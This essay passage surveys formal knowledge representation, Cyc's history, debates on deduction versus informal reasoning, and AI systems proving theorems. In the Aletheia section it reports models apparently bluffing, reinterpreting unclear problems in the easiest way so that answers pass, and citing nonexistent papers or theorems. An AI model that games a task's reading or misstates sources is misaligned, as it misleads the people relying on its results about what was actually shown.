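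In EL, a description logic with "and" and "there exists" but no "or" or "not", a program can work out which classes contain which others by filling in two tables. One records pairs of classes where every member of the first belongs to the second, and the other records facts such as "every grandparent has a child who is a parent". A few fixed rules add entries and never remove any. With n classes, the first table has room for n² entries and the second for n² per relation, so the program's running time grows only as a modest power of n.

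In full first-order logic, the same kind of question is undecidable. For any first-order statement φ, we can define a class B that contains everything if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Every object must then belong to B exactly when φ has a proof. A program that could always answer questions about classes could therefore decide whether any first-order statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. EL avoids this problem because its definitions cannot express arbitrary first-order statements.

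The three-blocks puzzle can't be solved in EL, because it requires reasoning by cases and EL can't express the alternatives. An EL reasoner would stop quickly without the answer. Richer description logics have "or" and "not" and remain decidable, but their worst cases take exponential time or longer.

These results are about guarantees. A prover for full first-order logic may well answer the grandparent question in milliseconds, but its users can't know in advance which questions will keep it running forever, and this matters a great deal to a hospital that needs an answer to every query. OWL, the standard web language for ontologies (formal vocabularies of classes and relations, with axioms about them), is therefore based on description logics. Its current version has three restricted profiles for faster reasoning, one of them built on EL. SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than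 300,000 concepts, uses a logic of this kind, and reasoners can compute its whole class hierarchy within minutes.

*Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) describes other ways to make reasoning faster. A reasoner can be allowed to miss some valid conclusions or occasionally draw invalid ones. A programmer can also replace deduction with a dedicated algorithm for a particular task. For example, a dedicated algorithm for finding the shortest route through a road network does much better than deduction from a definition of "shortest path". Cyc's builders eventually used dedicated algorithms on a very large scale.

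### Why Lenat started Cyc

Yuxi Liu's history of Cyc, published on *Yuxi on the Wired* in April 2025, traces the project to two earlier programs by its founder, Douglas Lenat. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts. It reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a space-battle tournament in 1981 by designing a fleet of 96 mostly small ships, while other players brought about 20 large ones. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. EURISKO eventually stopped producing interesting results too. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge, and that someone would have to give a program such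 a store by hand.

He also wanted to fix the brittleness of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules within a narrow field. Someone who described a rusty car to a medical system could get a diagnosis of measles, because the system had rules about reddish spots but none about cars.

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's ambitious computing programme. The team planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, and then some 30,000 more, but soon found that encyclopedias leave out most of what a reader has to know already. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Almost nobody writes such things down, since a reader would find them baffling or rude.

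Cyc's staff therefore collected what writers take for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how they worked from a sentence about a horse that someone led into a barn while "its" head was still wet. The reader knows that the head belongs to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. Cyc called the people who did this work ontologists. An ontologist would generalize "horses have heads" to "animals have heads", add that a thing with a head normally has just one, and write both in logic.

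Good generalizations greatly reduce the number of rules people have to write. Cyc's staff loaded the standard biological classification and added a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Stating each case separately, such as that no moose is a mouse, would take around a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing.

Lenat compared entering knowledge into Cyc by hand to priming a pump. He expected that once people had entered enough, Cyc would understand ordinary text well enough to learn the rest by reading.

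### CycL and its thousand reasoners

At first Cyc stored knowledge in simple records with slots, much like today's knowledge graphs. By the late 1980s Lenat's team had replaced these with a logical language, CycL, because people constantly say things that don't fit in slots, for example that one government hopes another will believe a third is bluffing. CycL contains all of first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements, about functions and about what the reasoning program is doing. Lenat and Marcus call it a higher-order logic and argue that no weaker logic can express as much as a natural language.

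However, CycL is not a version of Church's system, because its most general collection, Thing, is a member of itself, which Church's types forbid. Lenat and Marcus also do not describe a kernel that checks Cyc's conclusions.

In their worked example, Cyc must determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has rules such as "people love their children", "a first step is a significant accomplishment", and "people smile when something makes them happy". Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this with the rules, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps. The logic is valid, but the rules are true only by default, so the result is an argument rather than a proof. Cyc looks for arguments on both sides and prefers those from more specific rules.

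Long arguments can be fragile. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were independently 99% reliable, all hundred would be correct only about 37% of the time.

Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main difficulty. Speed was the harder problem, and Lenat's team eventually solved it by separating Cyc's knowledge from its reasoning methods. Every assertion has a clean version in CycL that a general theorem prover could in principle use. Beneath this, specialised programs keep redundant copies of the knowledge in whatever form suits them.

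To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to chain together dozens of statements about one place lying inside another. One of Cyc's specialised programs works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Another solves systems of linear equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc runs the fastest program that can make progress on a problem, chooses again from all of them for the simplified problem, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. When an application was too slow, the team showed an expert Cyc's reasoning, asked what shortcut the expert would take, and often wrote a new program that used it. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

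The general prover remained as a last resort. In a footnote, Lenat admits that more than a million consecutive queries that reached it timed out. About ten years before the paper, the team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Lenat and Marcus now call the assumption that all knowledge needs a single representation a trap, because it led to a vain search for a fast general algorithm for higher-order logic. They think such an algorithm probably doesn't exist.

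This is striking testimony from people who wanted general deduction to work, but it's less decisive than a million failures may suggest. The prover received only the queries that every specialist had failed to answer, and some of these presumably had no answer in the knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus don't report how another prover would have done on the same queries if someone had first picked out the relevant assertions.

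Jones's plan for SPaDE also relies on specialists, so experience with Cyc partly supports it. Unlike Cyc's, SPaDE's specialists are supposed to return theorems. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of every rule, but a bug in any of its 1,100 programs could still produce a wrong step.

### SUMO

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is a smaller, open project that still uses general provers. Ian Niles and Adam Pease presented it in 2001 as a merger of several existing ontologies of very general concepts, such as object, process and time. With its extensions to particular subjects, it contains roughly 80,000 axioms. Its language is mostly first-order, but it also lets a rule range over relations and one sentence appear inside another, as in "John believes that the bank is closed".

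Ordinary first-order provers can't process all of SUMO's language, so software translates it for them. The software replaces a rule about relations with a separate copy for each relation the rule could apply to, and turns the sentence about the bank into a label that the prover can match but not reason about. People can therefore write SUMO in an expressive language, but the translation loses some of the meaning. Because the provers are general, people can also use them to look for contradictions in SUMO, and have found some.

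### Why language models might need such a base

In their July 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus argue that language models learn to produce plausible text, which is often false. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its answers, revising its beliefs, and keeping track of "every" and "some". The last of these is needed to understand that every Swede has a king and every Swede has a mother, but that all Swedes have the same king while their mothers differ. According to the paper, the language models of the time struggled with most of the sixteen abilities. For example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it.

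They argue that the training text lacks the most basic knowledge. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages, none of which answers the question. Cyc contains such knowledge and could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for language models to train on. It could also check the models' answers, derive consequences they had missed, and supply a reason and a source for each step. A language model could in turn help translate English into CycL. GPT-3's first attempt looked impressive, but the team then noticed that its translation described a calendar date as touching a blue object.

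The most concrete evidence in the paper comes from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Databases of patients' genomes gave many statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc tried to explain each link by a chain of causes, from a gene to a protein to a reaction and finally to a symptom such as brittle bones. The chain often implied something else, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records. Using statistics to find links and logic to explain them is sensible, but the paper doesn't report how many links were confirmed this way or how many a simpler program would have found.

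Lenat and Marcus's argument about missing text has weakened since 2023, because later language models answer questions like the one about Romeo without a hand-built knowledge base. The knowledge was evidently easier to learn from text than they thought. Their demand for an audit trail holds up better, since each step of a Cyc argument comes with its source, whereas a language model's fluent explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. But they report no experiment in which a language model connected to Cyc outperforms the same model alone. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up their list of requirements but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and argues for another form of common-sense reasoning instead.

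### Two accounts of Cyc's record

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc contains tens of millions of assertions, and that building it took a team of about 50 people some 2,000 person-years over four decades. Liu estimates about 30 million assertions and a total cost of about $200 million. The spending figures don't agree well. Cycorp, which has run Cyc since the mid-1990s, says $100 million went into the first decade alone, whereas Liu found a total of $60 million up to 2002.

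By Cycorp's account, the investment paid off. Lenat declared Cyc essentially done in 2016 and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that would take a doctor's typed request, find patients for a clinical study, and explain why it had chosen them. Lenat also said that Cycorp had always been profitable and never taken on debt. His best evidence that common sense mattered commercially was that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were in the knowledge base before work for the clinic began.

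Liu considers Cyc a failure by Lenat's own standard, which was a machine that would learn for itself and reach general intelligence. He found detailed descriptions of only two applications, the hospital system and a database of terrorist groups. In his view, the known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems and database integration, which IBM and Oracle also sell. Cyc never took part in a public benchmark. Liu also quotes a 2015 complaint by Gary Marcus, later Lenat's co-author, and one other person that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

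Cycorp's secrecy makes both accounts hard to check. Clients may have had good results that they never published, and a small company that survives for decades is presumably selling something useful, though in Cycorp's case that may not have been common-sense reasoning. An anonymous commenter called catpolice, apparently a former employee, wrote that hand-crafted algorithms produced much of Cyc's output in client projects. Liu treats such recollections as unverified.

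Cyc still exists, though outsiders can see less of it than before. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, a free version of part of the knowledge base, in 2017, and its edition for researchers disappeared around 2019. Cycorp was still advertising machine reasoning on its website in December 2024. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the project continues.

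### What hand entry and deduction each explain

Cyc's history counts most clearly against entering knowledge by hand. The abstract of Lenat's 1995 paper, *CYC*, reports about a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work. In 2001 Lenat hoped that internet volunteers would bring the total to 100 million by 2007, but in 2015 it was still about 15 million. Cycorp also found that larger teams usually got less done in total.

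Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Lenat's pump may have started to work, or the newer assertions may have been business rules that clients had already written down.

A more serious problem is that Cyc still does not learn mostly by reading. Around 1991 Lenat expected it to do so once it held about 10 million facts. It now holds more than 30 million, and people still check each new axiom by hand. Slow manual entry was therefore only part of the failure. Cyc also never learned to translate ordinary English reliably into CycL, and adding axioms did not fix that. If language models can do this translation faithfully, Cyc's successors may not face the same bottleneck.

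The lessons about deduction are less clear. Cyc's builders had strong reasons to want a general prover, but they ended up without one. This is evidence that a large knowledge base in an expressive language needs specialised reasoners, at least when it has to answer people in seconds. It doesn't show that deduction itself failed, because Cycorp never published a test separating the contribution of the axioms from that of the hand-written programs. It also doesn't transfer directly to a mathematical library, where every entry is exact and a prover may be able to run overnight.

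### A successor to Cyc

Chaudhri and colleagues want to try again in the open. Their proposal came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers in 2025, and they think AI still lacks a general source of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. Developers of household robots, for instance, currently have to build the everyday knowledge for each project from scratch. The authors also see a need wherever the rules are known and mistakes are costly, as in calculating income tax. (They also cite chatbots' poor arithmetic, which has dated badly now that models can write and run a program to do the sums.)

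They find existing resources too weak. Wikidata and ConceptNet store knowledge mostly as triples, such as "knife, used for, cutting". In biomedicine, a drug may raise the activity of a gene in one context and lower it in another, which is hard to express in a triple. They therefore want a more expressive language than OWL. Their candidates include several kinds of logic programming, methods for probability and causation, and Lean, but they don't choose one. They would rather build shared infrastructure than argue about the ideal representation. They want engineers to be able to install a module of knowledge as easily as a Python library, and they want each entry to include its source and the context in which it holds.

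This avoids Cycorp's closed ontology and its dependence on one small team, but it gives up the common language that let Cyc's programs work on the same problem. Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge written in one formalism usually can't be used in another, and that no easy translation exists. They suggest a standard for exchanging knowledge between formalisms, like the existing one for OWL, though agreeing on one for more expressive languages would be much harder. They also want to test whether adding a body of knowledge improves a system's performance on real tasks, because this is the evidence that Cyc's forty-year record most notably lacks.

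## The case for informal reasoning with formal proof as a check

Cyc's builders gave up on general deduction but kept their knowledge in logic. Other researchers would also give up storing knowledge in logic. They think an AI system should reason in ordinary language, or in whatever representations a neural network learns from data, and use formal proof only where certainty is worth the extra effort. Such a system would need a formal knowledge base mainly for checking. The philosophical argument for this view dates from the 1980s, when a prominent supporter of logic in AI changed his mind. The best evidence came much later, when language models began to prove new theorems in ordinary mathematical prose.

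### McDermott's doubts about deduction

In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down common sense in first-order logic. McDermott (1987) recalls in *A critique of pure reason* that the idea was attractive because logic has a precise theory of what its formulas mean, so researchers could study what people know without first building programs to use the knowledge. People who share this aim call themselves logicists. Drew McDermott, of Yale, had been one of them, and his paper explains why he lost faith in the approach.

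He complained that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and everyday reasoning rarely offers that guarantee. One of his examples is inferring from an empty soda cup that somebody probably drank the soda, though somebody may have spilled it. He also pointed out that people don't prove their plans will work. No list of true facts about cars guarantees that the man in McCarthy's example will get to the airport, since the battery may be flat.

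A logicist can always turn such an inference into a deduction by adding a premise, for instance that cars always start. But the premise is false, and the hard part of the reasoning is now deciding when it is safe to assume it.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott. He added that any set of beliefs has endless valid consequences, nearly all of them useless. From "it is raining", for example, one may deduce "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". Logic doesn't determine which deductions are worth making. That depends on what the reasoner wants, so two agents with the same beliefs could be, in Doyle's words, "competent or comatose". He still thought researchers should specify knowledge formally before they write programs, and that McDermott was too quick to abandon this. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared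 McDermott to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes someone will find a flaw in the reasoning. They thought he hadn't gone far enough.

### The logicists' replies

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* is one of two unsigned drafts from October 1986 in McCarthy's files at Stanford. It argues that the important question is which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, whether or not people make them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry can use a mental picture to see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. The same conclusion follows by deduction, which machines can use. Nobody could deduce what an ALGOL program does until someone invented a formal semantics for ALGOL. Each such advance took years of foundational work, and according to the draft, common-sense physics will probably take years too.

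This is a good reply for geometry and programming languages, where the foundational work succeeded, but it gives less reason to expect the same success with soda cups.

The other draft, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), concedes more, accepting that the soda-cup inference involves more than deduction but insisting that deduction is an essential part of it. A planner does something very like proving that the plan will work within a model of the situation, but building the model and deciding that it is close enough to reality also take other kinds of reasoning. The draft also defends logics that let a reasoner withdraw conclusions; such logics were then less than ten years old. It closes with a bet that anyone who devises a rival formalism for general common-sense knowledge will end up reintroducing most of logic.

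Language models mostly avoid this bet because nobody devised a formalism for them to store common sense in, although the English they reason in does have words for "or", "not" and "every".

McDermott's critics also had an answer to the problem of useless deductions. Moore (1981), in *Automatic Deduction For Commonsense Reasoning*, had already suggested telling the prover which steps to try in each domain. Cyc later developed this idea about as fully as possible, but its general prover still contributed nothing.

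Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credited the logicists with two lasting insights: the content of knowledge matters more than the program that uses it, and knowledge stated as facts can serve purposes its author never foresaw. He objected to the privileged place they gave to deduction, because people also reason from examples and analogies, and make faulty but useful guesses that they then repair. The most successful language-model systems for mathematics now work in roughly this last way, by guessing and then repairing their guesses.

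### Wang's argument from insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, objects to classical proof on more general grounds. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, so an intelligent agent always has to act before it knows enough and before it has finished thinking. According to the abstract of *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (Wang, 2011), traditional models of rationality assume that at least some knowledge or resources are sufficient, and minor revisions can't fix these models.

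In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang answers philosophers who thought Gödel's theorem showed that machines could never match the human mind. He accepts the theorem but denies that an AI system has to be the kind it describes, with axioms that never change and theorems that never contradict one another. In his view, it can instead be an "open" system, which keeps receiving new knowledge, draws plausible conclusions that later information may overturn, and may contain contradictions at any moment.

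A delivery robot that has found a side door open every morning for a month should plan to use that door tomorrow. It can't prove that the door will be open, because tomorrow may be a holiday, but waiting for a proof would delay its deliveries.

Wang also distinguishes mathematical problems from everyday ones. Sorting a list is a mathematical problem, and one algorithm gives the correct answer for every list. People solve riddles and translate text with whatever method occurs to them in each case, and their solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. He thinks the main error of much AI research is to treat everyday reasoning as mathematical reasoning.

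This argument is strong against an agent that reaches all its conclusions by proof from fixed axioms, but much weaker against one that only sometimes uses proof. If a theorem follows from certain axioms, it still follows however little else the agent knows. An agent with limited time can give a prover ten seconds and try something else if it fails. Wang even counts logics with revisable conclusions among his open systems.

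His own design leaves room for formal proof. He has spent years on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, whose logic has no axioms or theorems, only beliefs supported by varying amounts of evidence. *Statement as Term*, a set of notes on NARS, explains that the system can still learn or create a formal theory and prove theorems within it. To use a theorem, NARS maps the theory's symbols onto things it knows from experience.

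SPaDE has a similar division, with informal agents outside and formal specialists inside. Jones and Wang therefore disagree mostly about how much of an agent's knowledge belongs in the formal part. Language models have got surprisingly far in mathematics without formal proof, even though Jones's approach should have its greatest advantage there.

### From the olympiad to research

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. Google DeepMind's model, Gemini Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language, which people had to read to mark.

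Olympiad problems are now a fairly easy test. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that a January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computation to score as well on olympiad-style problems. It also solved the sixth problem from 2025, although the problem had been public for six months.

Feng and his colleagues at DeepMind used Deep Think to build Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a third part revises the solution. They repeat this until the verifier approves the solution or the agent runs out of attempts. Aletheia does all of this in natural language, unlike DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean.

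The verifier runs on the same underlying model as the writer, but the team found that it catches many mistakes the writer misses if it sees only the finished solution and not the thinking that led there. They suggest that training may reward models for bluffing, or that a long train of thought makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Aletheia also often reports that it could not solve a problem. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but human experts judged more than 82% of its answers correct.

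In the best-known test, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Its verifier approved 212 answers. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, narrowed these down, and specialists then examined the remaining ones. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 came out as follows:

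| Verdict of the human graders | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Anyone who tried to write the 137 flawed arguments in Lean would probably have got stuck at the flaw. But a kernel would have accepted the 50 solutions that misread the question if the formal statement contained the same misreading. Aletheia tends to interpret an unclear question in whatever way makes it easiest, even when an expert would see at once that it wasn't meant that way.

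Nine of the 13 good answers had already been published. Aletheia found five of them in the literature and worked out four more itself, which people later found in print. One of those four problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students. Of the last four problems, Aletheia solved two completely and two in part. Feng and colleagues say that none of these four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had also turned out not to be new. A proof checker could not have detected that a solution was already known, because it checks only whether the proof is valid.

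Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that academic mathematicians released in February 2026. The mathematicians had already solved all ten but withheld their solutions until the deadline. Aletheia answered six, and most of the experts consulted on each problem judged its answer correct, though one vote was only five to two. The total combines the better answers from two runs, which got four and five problems right, and experts had to pick out the sound answers. OpenAI claimed six likely solutions from an internal model, but other people quickly found that one was wrong.

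The team's strongest result is a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia worked out all the mathematics without human help, using methods from another field that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who raised the question. A human author wrote the final text, took responsibility for it and submitted it for publication. DeepMind's mathematicians consider the result publishable, but not a major advance.

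Natural-language proofs can also miscite sources. Without internet access, DeepMind's models sometimes cited papers that don't exist. With a search engine, they mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for theorems the papers don't contain. A Lean proof avoids this problem because it can only use theorems that are in the library or that it proves itself.

For now, people often do the checking themselves. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimization method that Yurii Nesterov had published in 1983. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu read each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back, and after about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The full proof took a few more days. This worked because Ryu is an expert and could see where each attempt went wrong. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine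 that the successes are scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures", so stories like Ryu's are little evidence of how often models succeed.

### The Jacobian conjecture and the cost of checking

The most famous problem an AI model has settled in this way, as of July 2026, was also one of the easiest to check. It concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example it is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Here, the map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v) does so.

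Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model found a counterexample, which an Anthropic employee announced on a Sunday in July. The counterexample is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, said that someone had checked it in Lean by the time he woke the next morning.

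This is how the informal view is supposed to work, with a model finding an answer by any means and a proof assistant then confirming it. But a counterexample like this is a very favourable case, because checking it only requires computing one determinant and substituting three points into a formula, which a computer algebra system could have done without any library of proofs. The result is good evidence that discovery doesn't need to be formal, but it gives only weak support for trusting long informal arguments.

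Buzzard doubted in July that language models could write a delicate 150-page proof, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. Models have improved so quickly that this limitation may not last long. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of which have Lean proofs. Anyone who wants to rely on a manuscript without one has to find an expert willing to read it. After the Erdős run, DeepMind's mathematicians needed nearly two weeks to complete a first pass through Aletheia's 212 answers.

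### Why a reliable checker helps search

Min and colleagues, who want whole theories formalized, acknowledge that informal reasoning is more flexible. It needs no special syntax and works in any subject, and systems that use it can learn from far more text. But the 722 manuscripts strengthen their point that people can rely on a formal proof without reading it. Min and colleagues add that proofs of difficult theorems are hard to read in any language, so keeping them informal doesn't make them much easier to read.

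Aletheia is evidence against their other argument, that only formal reasoning can improve by search. It also searches, by writing and revising attempts until one passes. Deep Think's scores rose as it spent more computation on each problem, before levelling off.

The stronger argument is that a search is only as reliable as the check on its results. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred at a hard problem is right, and that an informal verifier approves every correct attempt but also one wrong attempt in twenty. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would approve 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the approved proofs would be right. Making more attempts would not change this percentage, and on harder problems it would be lower. A sound kernel approves no wrong proofs, so a system that uses one can search for as long as compute allows, and we can trust whatever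 passes, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the problem. Aletheia's record on the Erdős problems shows the same pattern. Its verifier had approved all 200 graded answers, and more than two-thirds were fundamentally flawed.

Formal checking is therefore most valuable on the hardest problems, where correct attempts are rare. For routine work, where most attempts are right, an informal verifier may be good enough, and avoiding the occasional mistake may not justify the effort of a formal proof.

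### Farmer's free approach

Farmer proposes a compromise he calls the free approach to formal mathematics. Everything except the proofs must be formal, and the proofs may be formal, traditional or a mixture. He thinks most people who use mathematics care more about communicating ideas than about certifying them. He would reserve fully formal proof for results that are very complex, poorly understood or needed for critical applications.

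The approach has three other requirements. The logic must be close to ordinary mathematical practice. Users should be able to choose how much software they want, from simple typesetting to a full proof assistant. The library should be a network of small theories linked by translations, with each topic developed at the most convenient level of abstraction.

For example, a monoid is a collection with an associative operation · and an element e that leaves everything unchanged, so that e·x = x and x·e = x. Whole numbers under addition form a monoid, with 0 as e, and so do strings of letters under joining, with the empty string as e. In the theory of monoids one can state formally that no other element behaves like e:

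∀d ([∀x (d·x = x ∧ x·d = x)] ⇒ d = e)

The proof can be a sentence of ordinary prose: d·e equals e because d leaves e unchanged, and d·e equals d because e leaves d unchanged, so d = e. The theorem then applies to numbers and strings without a new proof.

Farmer and a co-author have built a library of this kind for monoids, with 12 theories, 18 translations, 15 definitions and 36 theorems. Its logic, Alonzo, is a higher-order logic based on Church's type theory. All the proofs are traditional, with no mechanical checker, and the only software is a set of typesetting macros. The library shows that the method works on a small scale in a well-understood subject, where mistakes are unlikely to survive for long.

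Others have proposed different compromises. Tom Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, suggested using proof assistants to state theorems formally and leaving the proofs for later. Michael Kohlhase would leave some of the mathematics itself informal, not just the proofs.

Stating problems formally while leaving proofs informal would help AI systems avoid errors like the 50 Erdős answers that solved the wrong problem. If a person had stated each question in a formal language beforehand, Aletheia would have had much less room to reinterpret it. A reader or a checker would still have to catch the 137 flawed proofs. Translations between theories also make mistakes more serious, because they would turn a false theorem about monoids into false theorems about numbers, strings and everything else the library connects to monoids.

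Farmer expects language models to turn traditional proofs into formal ones fairly well when the surrounding definitions are solid. If so, a library could begin with informal proofs and certify them later, as checking gets easier. He thinks explaining a formal proof to a person will be much harder and will need human intelligence for the foreseeable future. This may be too pessimistic about models that write informally from the start. Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil and his colleagues asked DeepMind's systems to prove a simple case of a conjecture in algebraic geometry. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues could follow the proof line by line, and that reading it showed them how a much more general argument should go.

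## Can one logic express what other formal languages express?

Even Farmer's approach needs a formal language for definitions and theorems, and Jones claims that higher-order logic can express anything that other such languages can. The best evidence on this claim comes from Christoph Benzmüller of the University of Bamberg and his collaborators, who have spent more than a decade defining other logics inside higher-order logic and running provers on the results.

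### A modal logic inside higher-order logic

Modal logic adds an operator □ to ordinary logic. Depending on the application, □p may mean that p is necessarily true, that someone knows p, or that p ought to be the case. "Seven is prime" and "Paris is the capital of France" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true, so no function from truth values to truth values can define □. Logicians instead evaluate formulas at possible worlds. □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it.

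This account translates directly into higher-order logic. We add a type of worlds and a relation R, where R(w, v) means that v is accessible from w. A modal proposition becomes a function from worlds to truth values, which returns "true" for the worlds where the proposition holds. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, then defines the operators in the following way, with ⊃ for the modal language's own "implies":

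- □p = λw. ∀v (R(w, v) ⇒ p(v))
- p ⊃ q = λw. (p(w) ⇒ q(w))

A modal formula p is valid if it is true at every world, written ∀w p(w) in higher-order logic. This encoding, called a semantic embedding, adds only definitions, so any prover for higher-order logic can prove modal theorems.

For example, □p ⊃ p means that whatever is necessary is true. It follows if R is reflexive, so that every world is accessible from itself:

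1. The claim is ∀w (□p ⊃ p)(w).
2. By the definition of ⊃, this is ∀w (□p(w) ⇒ p(w)).
3. By the definition of □, this is ∀w ([∀v (R(w, v) ⇒ p(v))] ⇒ p(w)).
4. Take any world w and assume the part in square brackets.
5. Putting w for v gives R(w, w) ⇒ p(w).
6. R(w, w) is true because R is reflexive, so p(w) is true, which proves line 3.

The converse also holds, and its proof quantifies over properties. Suppose □p ⊃ p is valid for every p. Choose any world w and let p be λv. R(w, v), the property of being accessible from w. Then □p is true at w, because every world accessible from w is accessible from w. So p is also true at w, which means that R(w, w) holds.

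Different conditions on R give different modal logics. Reflexivity suits necessity and knowledge but not obligation, because people don't always do what they ought to. Logics of obligation usually require only that every world has at least one accessible world, which prevents anything from being both obligatory and forbidden.

Software can also show that a condition is too weak. Benzmüller used Nitpick, Isabelle's counterexample finder, to test whether reflexivity also guarantees □p ⊃ □□p. Nitpick found a counterexample with three worlds. The third world has access only to itself and the first, the first has access to itself and the second, and p fails only at the second. So □p is true at the third world but false at the first, which makes □□p false at the third.

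### Shallow and deep embeddings

The embedding above is shallow, which means it replaces each modal formula with its meaning and loses the formula's form. For example, p and ¬¬p are true at the same worlds, so they become the same function, and no theorem can distinguish them. Proving that a set of rules can derive every valid modal formula requires referring to the formulas themselves.

A deep embedding keeps formulas as data. Each formula is a tree built from atoms and operators, and a separate definition specifies when a tree is true at a world. Since ¬¬p is now a larger tree than p, one can define the length of a formula or prove something about all formulas by induction. But provers can no longer work directly with a formula's meaning, and people have to define operations that higher-order logic would otherwise supply. For example, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) had to define substitution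 and the renaming of variables for their deep version when they added quantifiers to the modal language in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*.

Benzmüller wrote a deep and two shallow embeddings in Isabelle and proved that they agree, so a user can find a proof with a shallow embedding and transfer it to the deep one. For logic without quantifiers, Isabelle proved the agreement automatically by induction on the structure of formulas. Quantifiers made this harder because a formal language has only countably many variables, while a model may contain uncountably many individuals, and the lightest shallow embedding initially covered only the individuals that some variable named. Benzmüller and Kirchner solved this by proving a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which shows that every model contains a countable part in which the same formulas are true.

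These proofs show that the embeddings agree with one another. A person still has to check that the deep embedding matches the intended logic, but its definition of truth is only a few lines long and follows the textbooks closely.

A choice that looks technical can commit users to a philosophical claim. For example, Benzmüller and Kirchner assume that every world contains the same individuals. Suppose every actual thing is necessarily made of matter. Under their assumption, it follows that, necessarily, everything is made of matter. Someone who thinks there could have been ghosts would reject this inference and would need an embedding in which different worlds can contain different things. One such embedding adds a predicate for the things that exist at each world.

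### What Benzmüller's group has embedded

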